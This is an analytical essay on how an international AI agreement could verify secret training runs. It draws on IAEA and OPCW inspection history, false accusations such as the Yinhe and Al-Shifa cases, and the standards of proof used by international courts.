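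A 2009 Carnegie Endowment commentary said that by early that year the agency had "strong evidence" but "no proof" that the building was a reactor, and it urged a special inspection. Heinonen, the agency's former head of safeguards, made the same case in 2010. Glyn Davies, the American envoy to the agency, said that several countries on the Board were starting to ask whether it was time for a special inspection, according to The National's *Nuclear inspectors weigh Syria inquest*.

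The decision belonged to the Director General, who by then was Yukiya Amano. The Board could ask for a special inspection but could not order one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe*. Amano thought it "possible, or quite possible" that the building had been a reactor, VOA reported, but his analysts could not identify where the uranium came from. He called a special inspection "one of the options" but said he would keep asking Syria to cooperate for now, according to The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*. Syria offered nothing new in response to his letter asking for prompt access, according to diplomats cited in Ynet's *Sources say Syria stonewalls IAEA*.

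Amano may have had further reasons not to request a special inspection in Syria. North Korea had shown that a refused special inspection could turn into an international crisis, and at Dair Alzour inspectors would have found a new building on top of the rubble. The evidence also differed from that in the North Korean case, where the plutonium the country had declared contradicted its account. The Syrian case relied on intelligence about a destroyed building and on uranium particles that no one could trace.

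His predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had also been wary of outside intelligence. Writers at the Washington Institute criticised him for talking about investigating "the veracity of the information" that others had supplied on Iran and Syria, because they thought it was up to those two countries to cooperate. But it is sensible for an international agency to check a government's accusation before acting on it. ElBaradei's critics made a stronger point that delay helps the accused government, since Syria had already had time to clear the site.

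### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran has also questioned whether some of the material behind the agency's suspicions of past weapons work was authentic, and worried that resolving those suspicions would expose its conventional military and missile programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). In 2013 commentators called for a special inspection of Parchin, a military site. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) objected that most of them were confusing special inspections with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

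The agency does not appear to have requested a special inspection of Iran in 2025 or 2026, although there was more and more that it could not verify. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. As with North Korea, the Board based its finding on a failure to cooperate, this time over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) names four such sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2019.

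Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In February 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60%, not far below weapons grade. The agency asked to inspect the relevant tunnels based on these images, but Iran did not agree. The Director General's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), describes this exchange and states that the agency does not know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is.

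The 1992 images came from intelligence services, so North Korea could call them forgeries. Commercial images are harder to dismiss as forgeries because other governments can buy their own, but even with these images, inspectors did not get into the tunnels.

On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's Board declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran provide complete information and access, the same words it had used about North Korea in 1993. Its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions and does not mention special inspections. One likely reason is that such inspections would have added little, since the agency already had a right to inspect Iran's declared facilities and material but was not getting access to most of them.

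In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 of its 35 members in favour. It reported Iran for failing to cooperate with the investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, appealed for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October. In November Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring meant blaming the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

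## Why no chemical challenge inspection has taken place, and what mistaken accusations cost

The IAEA has asked to see suspected sites, although North Korea and Iran kept its inspectors out. By contrast, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, the related procedure for suspected attacks.

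No challenge inspection has taken place, even though governments have suspected each other of violations. At the convention's 2003 review conference, the United States said it believed Iran already had stocks of blister, blood and choking agents, and it named Sudan as another concern. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, reports that Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base. None of these accusations led to a request for inspectors.

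### Why accusers have not asked

Governments rarely explain why they did not act, so the reasons no chemical challenge inspection has taken place are partly guesswork. The fullest discussion is a chapter by Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). His first explanation is that governments fear inspectors will find nothing. That would not prove there was nothing to find, but the public may think it does, and the accuser would then find it harder to justify acting on its own.

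Suppose a government is 80% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find evidence of a real violation half the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a violation should fall only to about 67%, but the accused state would still announce that inspectors had cleared it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wanted stronger action against Russia, suggested that the United States or an ally could request an inspection of Russian sites in *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021). It shared the worry, however, that Russia might move its stocks first and claim exoneration when inspectors found nothing.

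Asada calculates that the timetable could give an accused state about 120 hours to remove evidence between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. Experts he cites think inspectors could still detect chemical production after that, because traces remain in reaction vessels even after thorough cleaning. Computer files are easier to destroy than these traces, so states would probably fear an empty result more under an AI agreement.

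Asada's second explanation is that states fear retaliation. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran replied that American legislation violated the convention. That legislation lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives states no right of refusal. If Iran had answered an American inspection request with its own, the United States might have had to choose between opening a sensitive site and breaking the convention. The countries best able to analyse a rival's AI models are likely to have valuable data centres, so they would face the same choice.

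Asada's third concern is that a request could expose the accuser's intelligence sources. Under an AI agreement, the source most at risk might be an informant or an intercepted message that linked the training run to a particular building.

The idea that powerful allies could block an inspection is a less convincing explanation. In April 2018 Russia asked the OPCW's Executive Council to approve a joint British-Russian investigation into the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. FDD reports that six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. Even if all 23 members that backed the proposal or abstained had voted to block a challenge inspection, they would have been eight votes short.

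An ally can do more to protect a violator from the consequences. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN-OPCW body that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A government that expects an ally to protect the accused in this way has less to gain from requesting an inspection, even one that finds evidence.

Finally, states have found other ways to involve the OPCW. Over the past decade its staff have carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. Many of these missions did not need access to the suspected state, because the victims or samples were elsewhere. For example, when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was treated in Germany after falling ill in 2020, Germany asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW collected samples and found a nerve agent of the Novichok family. In July 2025 Ukraine asked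 the OPCW's governing body to investigate alleged Russian use of toxic munitions, according to a Reuters report reprinted by the Indian research institute IDSA (2025).

States also put questions to the suspected government, as a group did to Russia in 2021. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for clarification under Article IX. Russia replied eight days later, and France sent a further letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain called on the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own investigation into reported chemical weapons use in Sudan.

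These alternatives better explain why states made no requests after attacks than why they made none over suspected stockpiles. Iran's alleged stockpiles left no victims for doctors to test, so fears of finding nothing, provoking retaliation and exposing sources probably mattered more in that case.

A secret AI training run would be like the stockpile in this respect, except that the model itself might leave the country. Another state that had the weights could ask an AI inspectorate to repeat the forensic estimate without the accused state's permission. That would test the first claim in the case for an inspection, but it would not locate the training run.

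### Whether the unused right still deters

The right to request a challenge inspection can be useful even if no state exercises it. Asada considers deterrence the central purpose of these inspections, because a state that might have to open any site at short notice will find violations harder to hide. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, called them "a deterrent to would-be violators" as well as a way to establish facts.

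Members disagree about whether to use challenge inspections regularly. Britain argued that inspections would deter more effectively if states used them regularly where they had serious concerns. India objected that inspecting another country should not become a casual routine, and that members should first address the possibility of abuse. Tucker reports that some officials and analysts feared the provisions would lose their political credibility if they remained unused.

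Fear of an inspection may have kept some governments from starting chemical weapons programmes, though we cannot count the programmes that never started. It did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons. In May 2026, after the Assad government had fallen, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons that the old government had never declared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*. They could do this because the new government cooperated.

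The practical arrangements for a short-notice inspection are also incomplete. The OPCW trains inspectors for these inspections, but by the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry and 107 had not provided the radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warned that gaps like these could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. An AI agreement could avoid some of these gaps by making a state's inspection rights depend on having the arrangements in place.

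### The Uppsala study and the need for an accuser

The right to request a challenge inspection may depend too much on a government being willing to make an accusation, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Their work came out of an April 2026 research event that used arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

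Countries in two-party treaties inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use such inspectors 47.4% of the time. These institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, are in two-party treaties. An AI agreement with many members that included such protections would therefore be the first to do so.

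The three researchers also say that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They conclude that verification cannot depend on a state's willingness to accuse, and they propose letting anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically. They give no figures for the claim about great-power backing, and their published findings cover how treaties arrange inspections, not why governments decide against requesting them. Still, the OPCW's record supports the narrower point that a right to accuse may go unused for decades.

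An automatic trigger would remove the political hesitation, but it would depend more on the measurement. Suppose an inspectorate tests 200 models a year, two of which violate the agreement, and its method catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It would raise about six alarms, about four of them false. A government that hesitates before making an accusation may use the time to look for an innocent explanation. In three cases from the 1990s, the United States made or acted on accusations without ruling out such explanations.

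### The *Yinhe*, 1993

In late July 1993 American intelligence reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), an American diplomat recalled that officials thought it was "solid gold intelligence". Tony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on doing something about it.

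The United States said the *Yinhe* carried thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. China denied it. American warships and planes tracked the ship, which spent 24 days in international waters while diplomats looked for a port that would take it. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the governments had to negotiate an inspection from scratch. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described the plan as "novel and complex". The ship would dock at Dammam, where Saudi officials would direct the search.

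The inspectors searched the ship's 600 containers and found neither chemical. The State Department admitted this in a written statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused both. The ship's owner therefore bore the cost of the delay, and American intelligence was publicly embarrassed.

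The inspection established what was on the ship, but the United States never published the original intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell where it went wrong. It may have been right that someone had ordered the chemicals but wrong that anyone had loaded them.

### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Satellites had shown activity at the site that summer. Some American officials suspected a secret nuclear test, which would have violated the spirit of the test-ban treaty Russia had signed the year before. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

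The stations had recorded a real event, but further analysis placed it under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. In November the CIA reported that an outside panel had concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site.

The satellite pictures had made the suspicion look stronger than it was. Work at an active test site is common whether or not a nuclear explosion follows, so seeing it added little evidence of one. High power use at a large data centre in the months before a suspicious AI model appeared would be similarly weak evidence, because lawful training and ordinary customer traffic also use a lot of power.

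An inspection could have gone badly wrong here, because the CTBT limits the inspection area and a search centred on the test site would have missed the event by more than 100 kilometres. Inspectors would have found the activity that had caused suspicion but no explosion to explain it.

Russia had to answer a false accusation, and the error also hurt the treaty's supporters. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate that September, and its opponents cited the confusion as evidence that nobody could verify a test ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, though for several reasons. The mistake came to light within months, partly because independent seismologists could study the recordings.

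### Al-Shifa, 1998

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. The main physical evidence against the factory was a soil sample that an agent had collected nearby months earlier. American officials said a laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

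The government inferred from this that the factory was involved in making chemical weapons, and it connected the factory to Osama bin Laden. But a chemical in the soil outside a building does not show that anyone made it inside. It could have come from goods stored there or passing through, or the laboratory could have mistaken a related compound for it. Officials also said at first that the factory made no medicines, though it was one of Sudan's main producers of them.

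The factory's owner, Salah Idris, later commissioned tests of samples from the site, which found no EMPTA. These tests could not prove the first result wrong, because they used different samples taken after the strike. The United States did not release its own sample for independent testing, and it opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. American officials continued to defend the strike, so the dispute was never settled.

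The strike killed a night watchman and deprived Sudan of a large supply of medicines. The United States froze millions of dollars of Idris's money and released it in 1999 after he sued. Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until that year, so no state could have requested a challenge inspection before the strike. A negotiated visit like the one to the *Yinhe* might have tested the accusation with far less harm.

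### From a measurement to an accusation

The seismic reading in the Novaya Zemlya case was sound, and the chemical result from Al-Shifa may have been. Officials went wrong by inferring more than the measurements showed. They concluded from a tremor that there had been a test at a known site, and from a chemical in the soil that there was a weapons factory. A government could make the same mistake by treating a sound forensic compute estimate as proof that a certain company had secretly trained the model at a certain data centre.

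An inspection request could guard against this by stating separately the evidence for each step and the innocent explanations the accuser considered. The distinction still matters in chemical cases. Five European governments have accused Russia of killing Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* says it is unclear whether they have evidence beyond laboratory analyses of his samples, such as intelligence about a secret production programme. Laboratory results can identify a poison in a body, but a request to inspect a Russian laboratory would also need a reason to choose that laboratory.

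Past errors also make later accusations easier to dismiss. In November 2026 American officials spoke of "indications" that Iran was pursuing chemical or biological weapons. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, compared the claims to the false American case for invading Iraq, according to Press TV's *'Same fraudulent script'* (2026).

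## How international courts and investigators weigh technical evidence

Courts and official investigators have to say how sure they are, unlike a government that speaks of "indications". They apply a standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before they treat a fact as established, and it usually rises with the consequences of the finding. No international court appears to have ruled on an estimate of training compute, but several have ruled on evidence from satellite images, sea mines, river samples and phone records. Their reasoning shows why courts accept or reject technical evidence.

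### From suspicion to near-certainty

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Facts that would satisfy an objective observer that someone may have committed an offence | Arrest |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A sufficient and reliable body of information that would lead a prudent person to believe it | Fact-finding missions, international arrest warrants |
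| Preponderance of evidence | One side's evidence outweighs the other's | Ordinary disputes between states |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near-certainty | Criminal convictions, the gravest charges against states |

The boundaries between these standards are not sharp. Investigators at the OPCW (2020) consider "reasonable grounds" similar to reasonable suspicion, so the first two rows may differ little in practice. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, has no written rule on the standard of proof, and its judges use varying terms for it. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that phrases such as "convincing" and "fully conclusive" may be different names for a few basic standards.

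Amanda Bills, in a thesis held at Lund University, finds that the International Court of Justice's standard of proof is flexible but has limits. The Court asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations and for "sufficient" evidence in other cases. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* calls the standards for the use of force "extremely unclear". Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore do better to write their own standard than to refer to the Court's.

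### Proof when one state controls the territory

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 mines in the same channel. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ first found that the ships had hit mines from that field, because the damage fitted the type of mine the sweepers had found and ruled out the other types Albania had suggested.

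Britain had three theories about Albania's part. It barely argued that Albania had laid the mines itself, and offered no evidence for it. It argued more strongly that two Yugoslav ships had laid them in collusion with Albania. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified for Britain that he had seen sailors loading mines onto the ships. The Court said his testimony did not prove where the mines went, and that such a serious charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". Britain won on its third theory, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

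The Court's reasoning on this third theory matters most for a secret training run. It held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knows about every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another country, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court did not lower the standard of proof, and the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

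In the Corfu Channel case, two sets of facts persuaded the International Court of Justice that Albania must have known about the minefield. First, Albania had watched the strait closely and had even fired at passing ships, but after the British navy swept the mines, it protested to the UN only about the navy and never opened an inquiry. Second, its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelayers, which must have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast.

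The Court asked naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to test this second point. Their first report was not entirely conclusive, so the Court sent them to the site. On a moonless night, from a monastery on the coast, they saw a small blacked-out motor ship go by and heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. They concluded that coastguards keeping a normal lookout in normal weather must have noticed the operation.

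The Court found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić, dissenting, objected that nobody knew which night the mines had been laid, what the weather had been, or whether the lookouts had been at their posts. A forensic compute estimate also depends on assumptions, such as that the developer trained the model from scratch, and an accuser should list them before the accused does.

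Under the judgment, a state may also have to explain an unlawful act that occurred on its territory, and it cannot avoid this by claiming ignorance. A government could therefore have to answer questions about a suspicious AI model well before anyone had proved a violation.

Britain had swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence before someone removed them. The International Court of Justice ruled unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. It refused to recognise a right to intervene to collect evidence, because only the most powerful states could use such a right. But it still relied on what the sweep had found. Similarly, a state that stole a rival's model weights might be held responsible for the theft but still be able to use the weights to prove its claim about the model, unless the agreement, like the CTBT, admitted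 only lawfully gathered information.

Almost sixty years later, the ICJ was less willing to rely on inference in a case where Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide during the Bosnian war of the 1990s. In its 2007 judgment, the Court held that such grave charges required "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the crimes took place and that they were attributable to Serbia. Serbia had supplied records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia wanted the full versions. The Court did not order Serbia to produce them, and noted that Bosnia already had extensive documents from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. This suggests that judges may give an accuser less help in obtaining evidence when it has other sources.

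The Court decided that Serbia was not directly responsible for genocide, but found that it had failed to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica and had not fully cooperated with the tribunal (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). In both cases, the accuser failed to show that the state took part in the act but succeeded on a charge about what it knew or neglected. An accuser under an AI agreement could frame its case similarly, since it is easier to show that a government failed to declare a large training run on its territory than that it ordered one.

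### Evidence that points to a suspect without proving the case

During the Iran-Iraq war, the United States twice attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, claiming self-defence. It blamed Iran for a missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in October 1987 and for a mine that damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in April 1988. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States. The American defence failed if the evidence was insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile, and the court did not consider whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it.

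The evidence on the missile had several weaknesses:

- The satellite images of the alleged launch sites were not clear enough, even with expert help.
- A Kuwaiti officer described the missile's path ten years later. He had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the direction of flight.
- The United States had no fragments of this missile, only an analysis of fragments from earlier attacks.
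- Shipping and defence publications blamed Iran, but the Court could not tell what their original sources were.

On the last point, the Court repeated a warning from an earlier case that many reports of a fact may all come from one source, and are then no stronger evidence than that source. Likewise, if twenty newspapers and three governments quote one laboratory's estimate of a model's training compute, investigators still have only one estimate.

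The evidence on the mine was much better. Naval forces found other mines near where the warship was hit, and their serial numbers matched those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war were laying mines. Partly for this reason, it held that self-defence did not justify the American attacks. But it also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, because the attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between the two countries.

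A forensic match between a suspicious model and a company's earlier models would face the same objection. It may show where the technology came from, but someone else could have copied the weights and trained them further.

Circumstantial technical evidence can nevertheless meet the highest standard of proof. In February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed criminal court, tried four men in their absence. Much of the case came from phone companies' records, which showed the time of each call, the number called and the mast used, but not what anyone said. Investigators found eight phones that called only each other and whose users had apparently tracked Hariri's movements. The calls between these phones stopped about two minutes before the explosion.

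These phones were not registered to their real users, so analysts tried to identify the users by comparing the phones' movements with those of personal phones. If a secret phone and a personal phone kept using the same or neighbouring masts as they moved around, and were never far apart at the same moment, one person was probably carrying both. One such match means little in a crowded city, but each further match makes an innocent explanation less likely.

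In the *Ayyash* judgment of August 2020, the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash beyond reasonable doubt and acquitted the other three defendants. In March 2022 the appeal judges convicted two of those three on much the same records, after finding errors in how the trial judges had assessed the circumstantial evidence.

The trial judges also found no evidence that the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement prosecutors linked to the defendants, was involved, and no direct evidence of Syrian involvement. The phone patterns could be used to identify a man, but not the organisation behind him. Identifying the organisation responsible would be even harder with a compute estimate, because phone companies record calls as they happen, whereas an analyst has to infer a training run from the finished model.

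A state that refuses to cooperate with a court risks having its absence count against it. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, which killed all 298 people on board. The court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts strong and consistent inferences as proof. Its rules let it draw conclusions from a state's failure to take part, and Russia had stopped taking part. The judges could also rely on the missile fragments, intercepted calls and pictures of the launcher that a Dutch-led investigation had collected.

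### Rival data and experts who argue the case

In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina sued, arguing among other things that the mill was polluting the river. It also argued that a precautionary approach to the environment should oblige Uruguay to prove the mill safe. The court rejected this and left the burden of proof on Argentina. If states wanted an AI agreement to make developers prove their innocence, they would probably have to say so explicitly.

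Each side submitted a large amount of scientific material, and their measurements and conclusions contradicted each other. Some of the scientists also addressed the Court as members of their government's legal team, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The judges said it would have been more useful to hear these scientists as expert witnesses. They then weighed the data themselves and were not satisfied, for example, that the mill's discharges had caused an algal bloom in February 2009.

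In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but not its duties to protect the river (ICJ press release, 2010). Judge Christopher Greenwood thought the ordinary balance of probabilities was the right standard of proof because the charge was less grave than genocide. Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented because they thought the Court was not equipped to settle such a scientific dispute without help and should have appointed its own experts, as it had in *Corfu Channel*. The Court has appointed experts since then, including in a dispute over war damages between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda that it decided in 2022.

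A dispute over a compute estimate would probably resemble *Pulp Mills*. The accusing government would present its laboratory's figure, and the developer's engineers, who know the model far better, would present a lower one. A council of diplomats is even less able than judges to choose between the two figures.

### The OPCW's investigation team

Among arms control bodies, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team comes closest to making such judgements regularly. Member states created it in June 2018, after Russia ended the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria, and told it to identify who had used chemical weapons there. The team establishes facts, and the OPCW's political bodies decide what to do about them. It is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

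The Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons names a perpetrator only if it has "reasonable grounds", a standard its first report compares to the test for an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court. The team concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped two sarin bombs and a chlorine cylinder on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It described these as the only conclusions that investigators could reasonably reach from all the information, which sounds stricter than the standard requires. The team applied the standard to each step separately. It judged that the orders for attacks of this kind must have come from the top of the armed forces, but reported that it could not establish the specific chain of command.

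The team's fifth report, issued in January (OPCW, 2026), shows how much work it can take to meet even this middling standard. It concerns a chlorine cylinder that a Syrian helicopter dropped near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside experts and specialists. None of the people who supplied examination results and technical assessments had worked on the incident before. The OPCW had kept the cylinder on its own premises since April 2017.

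The investigators also examined the former Syrian government's claim that its opponents had staged the attack. They developed two versions of the claim, one with real chemicals and an old cylinder placed at the scene, and one with an empty cylinder and actors. They tested both against corrosion and paint chemistry and more than 40,000 simulated trajectories for the cylinder. The government that took over in December 2024 gave the team documents and access to the country, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations. The team still did not visit Kafr Zeita, because of security and logistical problems and because its experts expected to find little there after so many years.

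Russia objected to the team's existence, and *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) sets out its arguments. Russia said that identifying culprits was a matter for the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, and that the OPCW could acquire such a power only through an amendment to the convention. It also pointed out that only 82 of the 193 members had voted for the decision. That last argument is weak because the convention requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. The vote was 82 to 24, and 71 votes in favor would have been enough.

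Orakhelashvili also thinks the decision went beyond the OPCW's powers. He argues that the convention's verification system concerns whether states possess chemical weapons, and that judging a state's conduct in a war is a different task. The team's account of its mandate offers a partial answer, which is that the convention's Verification Annex already provides for investigations of alleged use and requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Still, reporting where a weapon came from is not quite the same as naming who used it, so the legal objection has some force.

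An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating from the start who may analyse a model, who may attribute it to a developer, and who decides whether a violation occurred. If members gave an inspectorate these powers only after a scandal, the accused state could challenge the inspectorate's mandate and ignore the evidence.

### What a compute estimate would need

An estimate should come with an error rate. The ICJ called the matching serial numbers "highly suggestive" without quantifying how suggestive they were, and perhaps no one could have. A forensic method can have a known error rate if its developers have tested it on models whose training is known. If the standard error is a factor of two and nothing else is known about the model, an estimate of twice the compute cap implies a probability of about 84% that the model exceeded the cap, and an estimate of four times the cap implies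 about 98%. A probability of 84% would satisfy a preponderance test but not a test of near-certainty.

Those percentages cover only the claim that the model exceeded the cap. A request also depends on the claims about the declaration, the country and the site. For all four together to be more likely than not, each must be about 84% likely given the ones before it, or almost 99% likely to reach 95% overall. Courts do not calculate like this, but the arithmetic helps explain why accusers so often prove the physical event and then lose because they cannot prove who was responsible.

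The accused must also be able to check the method. If a government submits only a number, it faces the objection that defeated the press reports in *Oil Platforms*, that nobody can check where it came from. The government should disclose its code, its assumptions and how it obtained the model. Analysts could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. This would do part of what the OPCW did by locking the cylinder away. If the analysts had access only through an interface, they would need dated records of every query and answer, since the company could later change the model.

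Replication helps most when the second team doesn't share the first team's assumptions. Two laboratories that guess the same number of training tokens and multiply it by the same parameter count will reach the same compute estimate, and both may be wrong. A better check would use a different method, or at least analysts who had no part in the first estimate, as the OPCW team required of its outside specialists.

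The experts who settle a disagreement should not work for either side. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories that it has designated in advance. An AI inspectorate could keep a similar list and test the laboratories on models with known training before any dispute arose. Neutral experts would be harder to find than in 1949, when the ICJ drew its experts from the navies of three uninvolved countries. Many of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies that a finding would help or hurt.

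### Whether an inspection request needs less proof

An inspection is meant to test a suspicion, so a request for one seems to need less proof than a finding of violation. The ICJ accepts a version of this argument when it orders temporary measures to protect a state's rights before deciding a case. At that stage, the rights need only be plausible. In January 2020, the Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, from genocide. It rejected Myanmar's argument that such a serious allegation required evidence of genocidal intent even at that stage.

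A numerical example illustrates the case for requiring less certainty for an inspection than for a formal finding of violation. Suppose that missing a real violation does four times as much harm as a needless inspection, and that inspectors would always detect a real one. An inspection is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation at the site is above 20%, the point at which the two expected harms are equal. A case with a 41% chance of being right would meet that threshold. A formal finding needs a far higher threshold because it may lead to sanctions or worse, so a mistake would do much more harm.

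But a public request for an inspection does harm even before the inspection takes place. For example, the OPCW team expressly said in its first report that it was not making a final finding, yet a blog on chemical weapons covered the report under the headline *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In April 2021, after the team's reports and Syria's failure to declare its remaining weapons, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. A company accused of secret training might lose customers and investors within hours, and they might not return even if an inspection found nothing.

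If publicity doubles the harm of a needless inspection, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 33%. If inspectors would also detect a real violation only half the time, the threshold rises to 50%, and the 41% case no longer meets it. Nobody knows the true ratios, and the example leaves out the value of deterring other violators. But it shows that "less than a finding" does not adequately specify how much evidence a request needs.

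Publicity causes part of the harm, and an agreement can postpone it. A state with a single plausible estimate could first put confidential questions to the accused government. On the reasoning in *Corfu Channel*, that government should not be allowed to plead ignorance. A formal request would go to a council of governments and probably leak, so the agreement could require reasonable grounds for each of the four claims before a state makes one. The confidential stage would give a guilty developer time to delete files, so the agreement would also need a duty to preserve training records from the moment the first question arrives.

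## Tests of forensic methods on models whose training is known

Researchers have tested forensic methods on dozens of open models whose actual figures are public, but most of these tests concern the number of parameters (N). The number of training tokens (D) matters just as much in the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, and methods for inferring D are much less developed.

### From the weights to a parameter count

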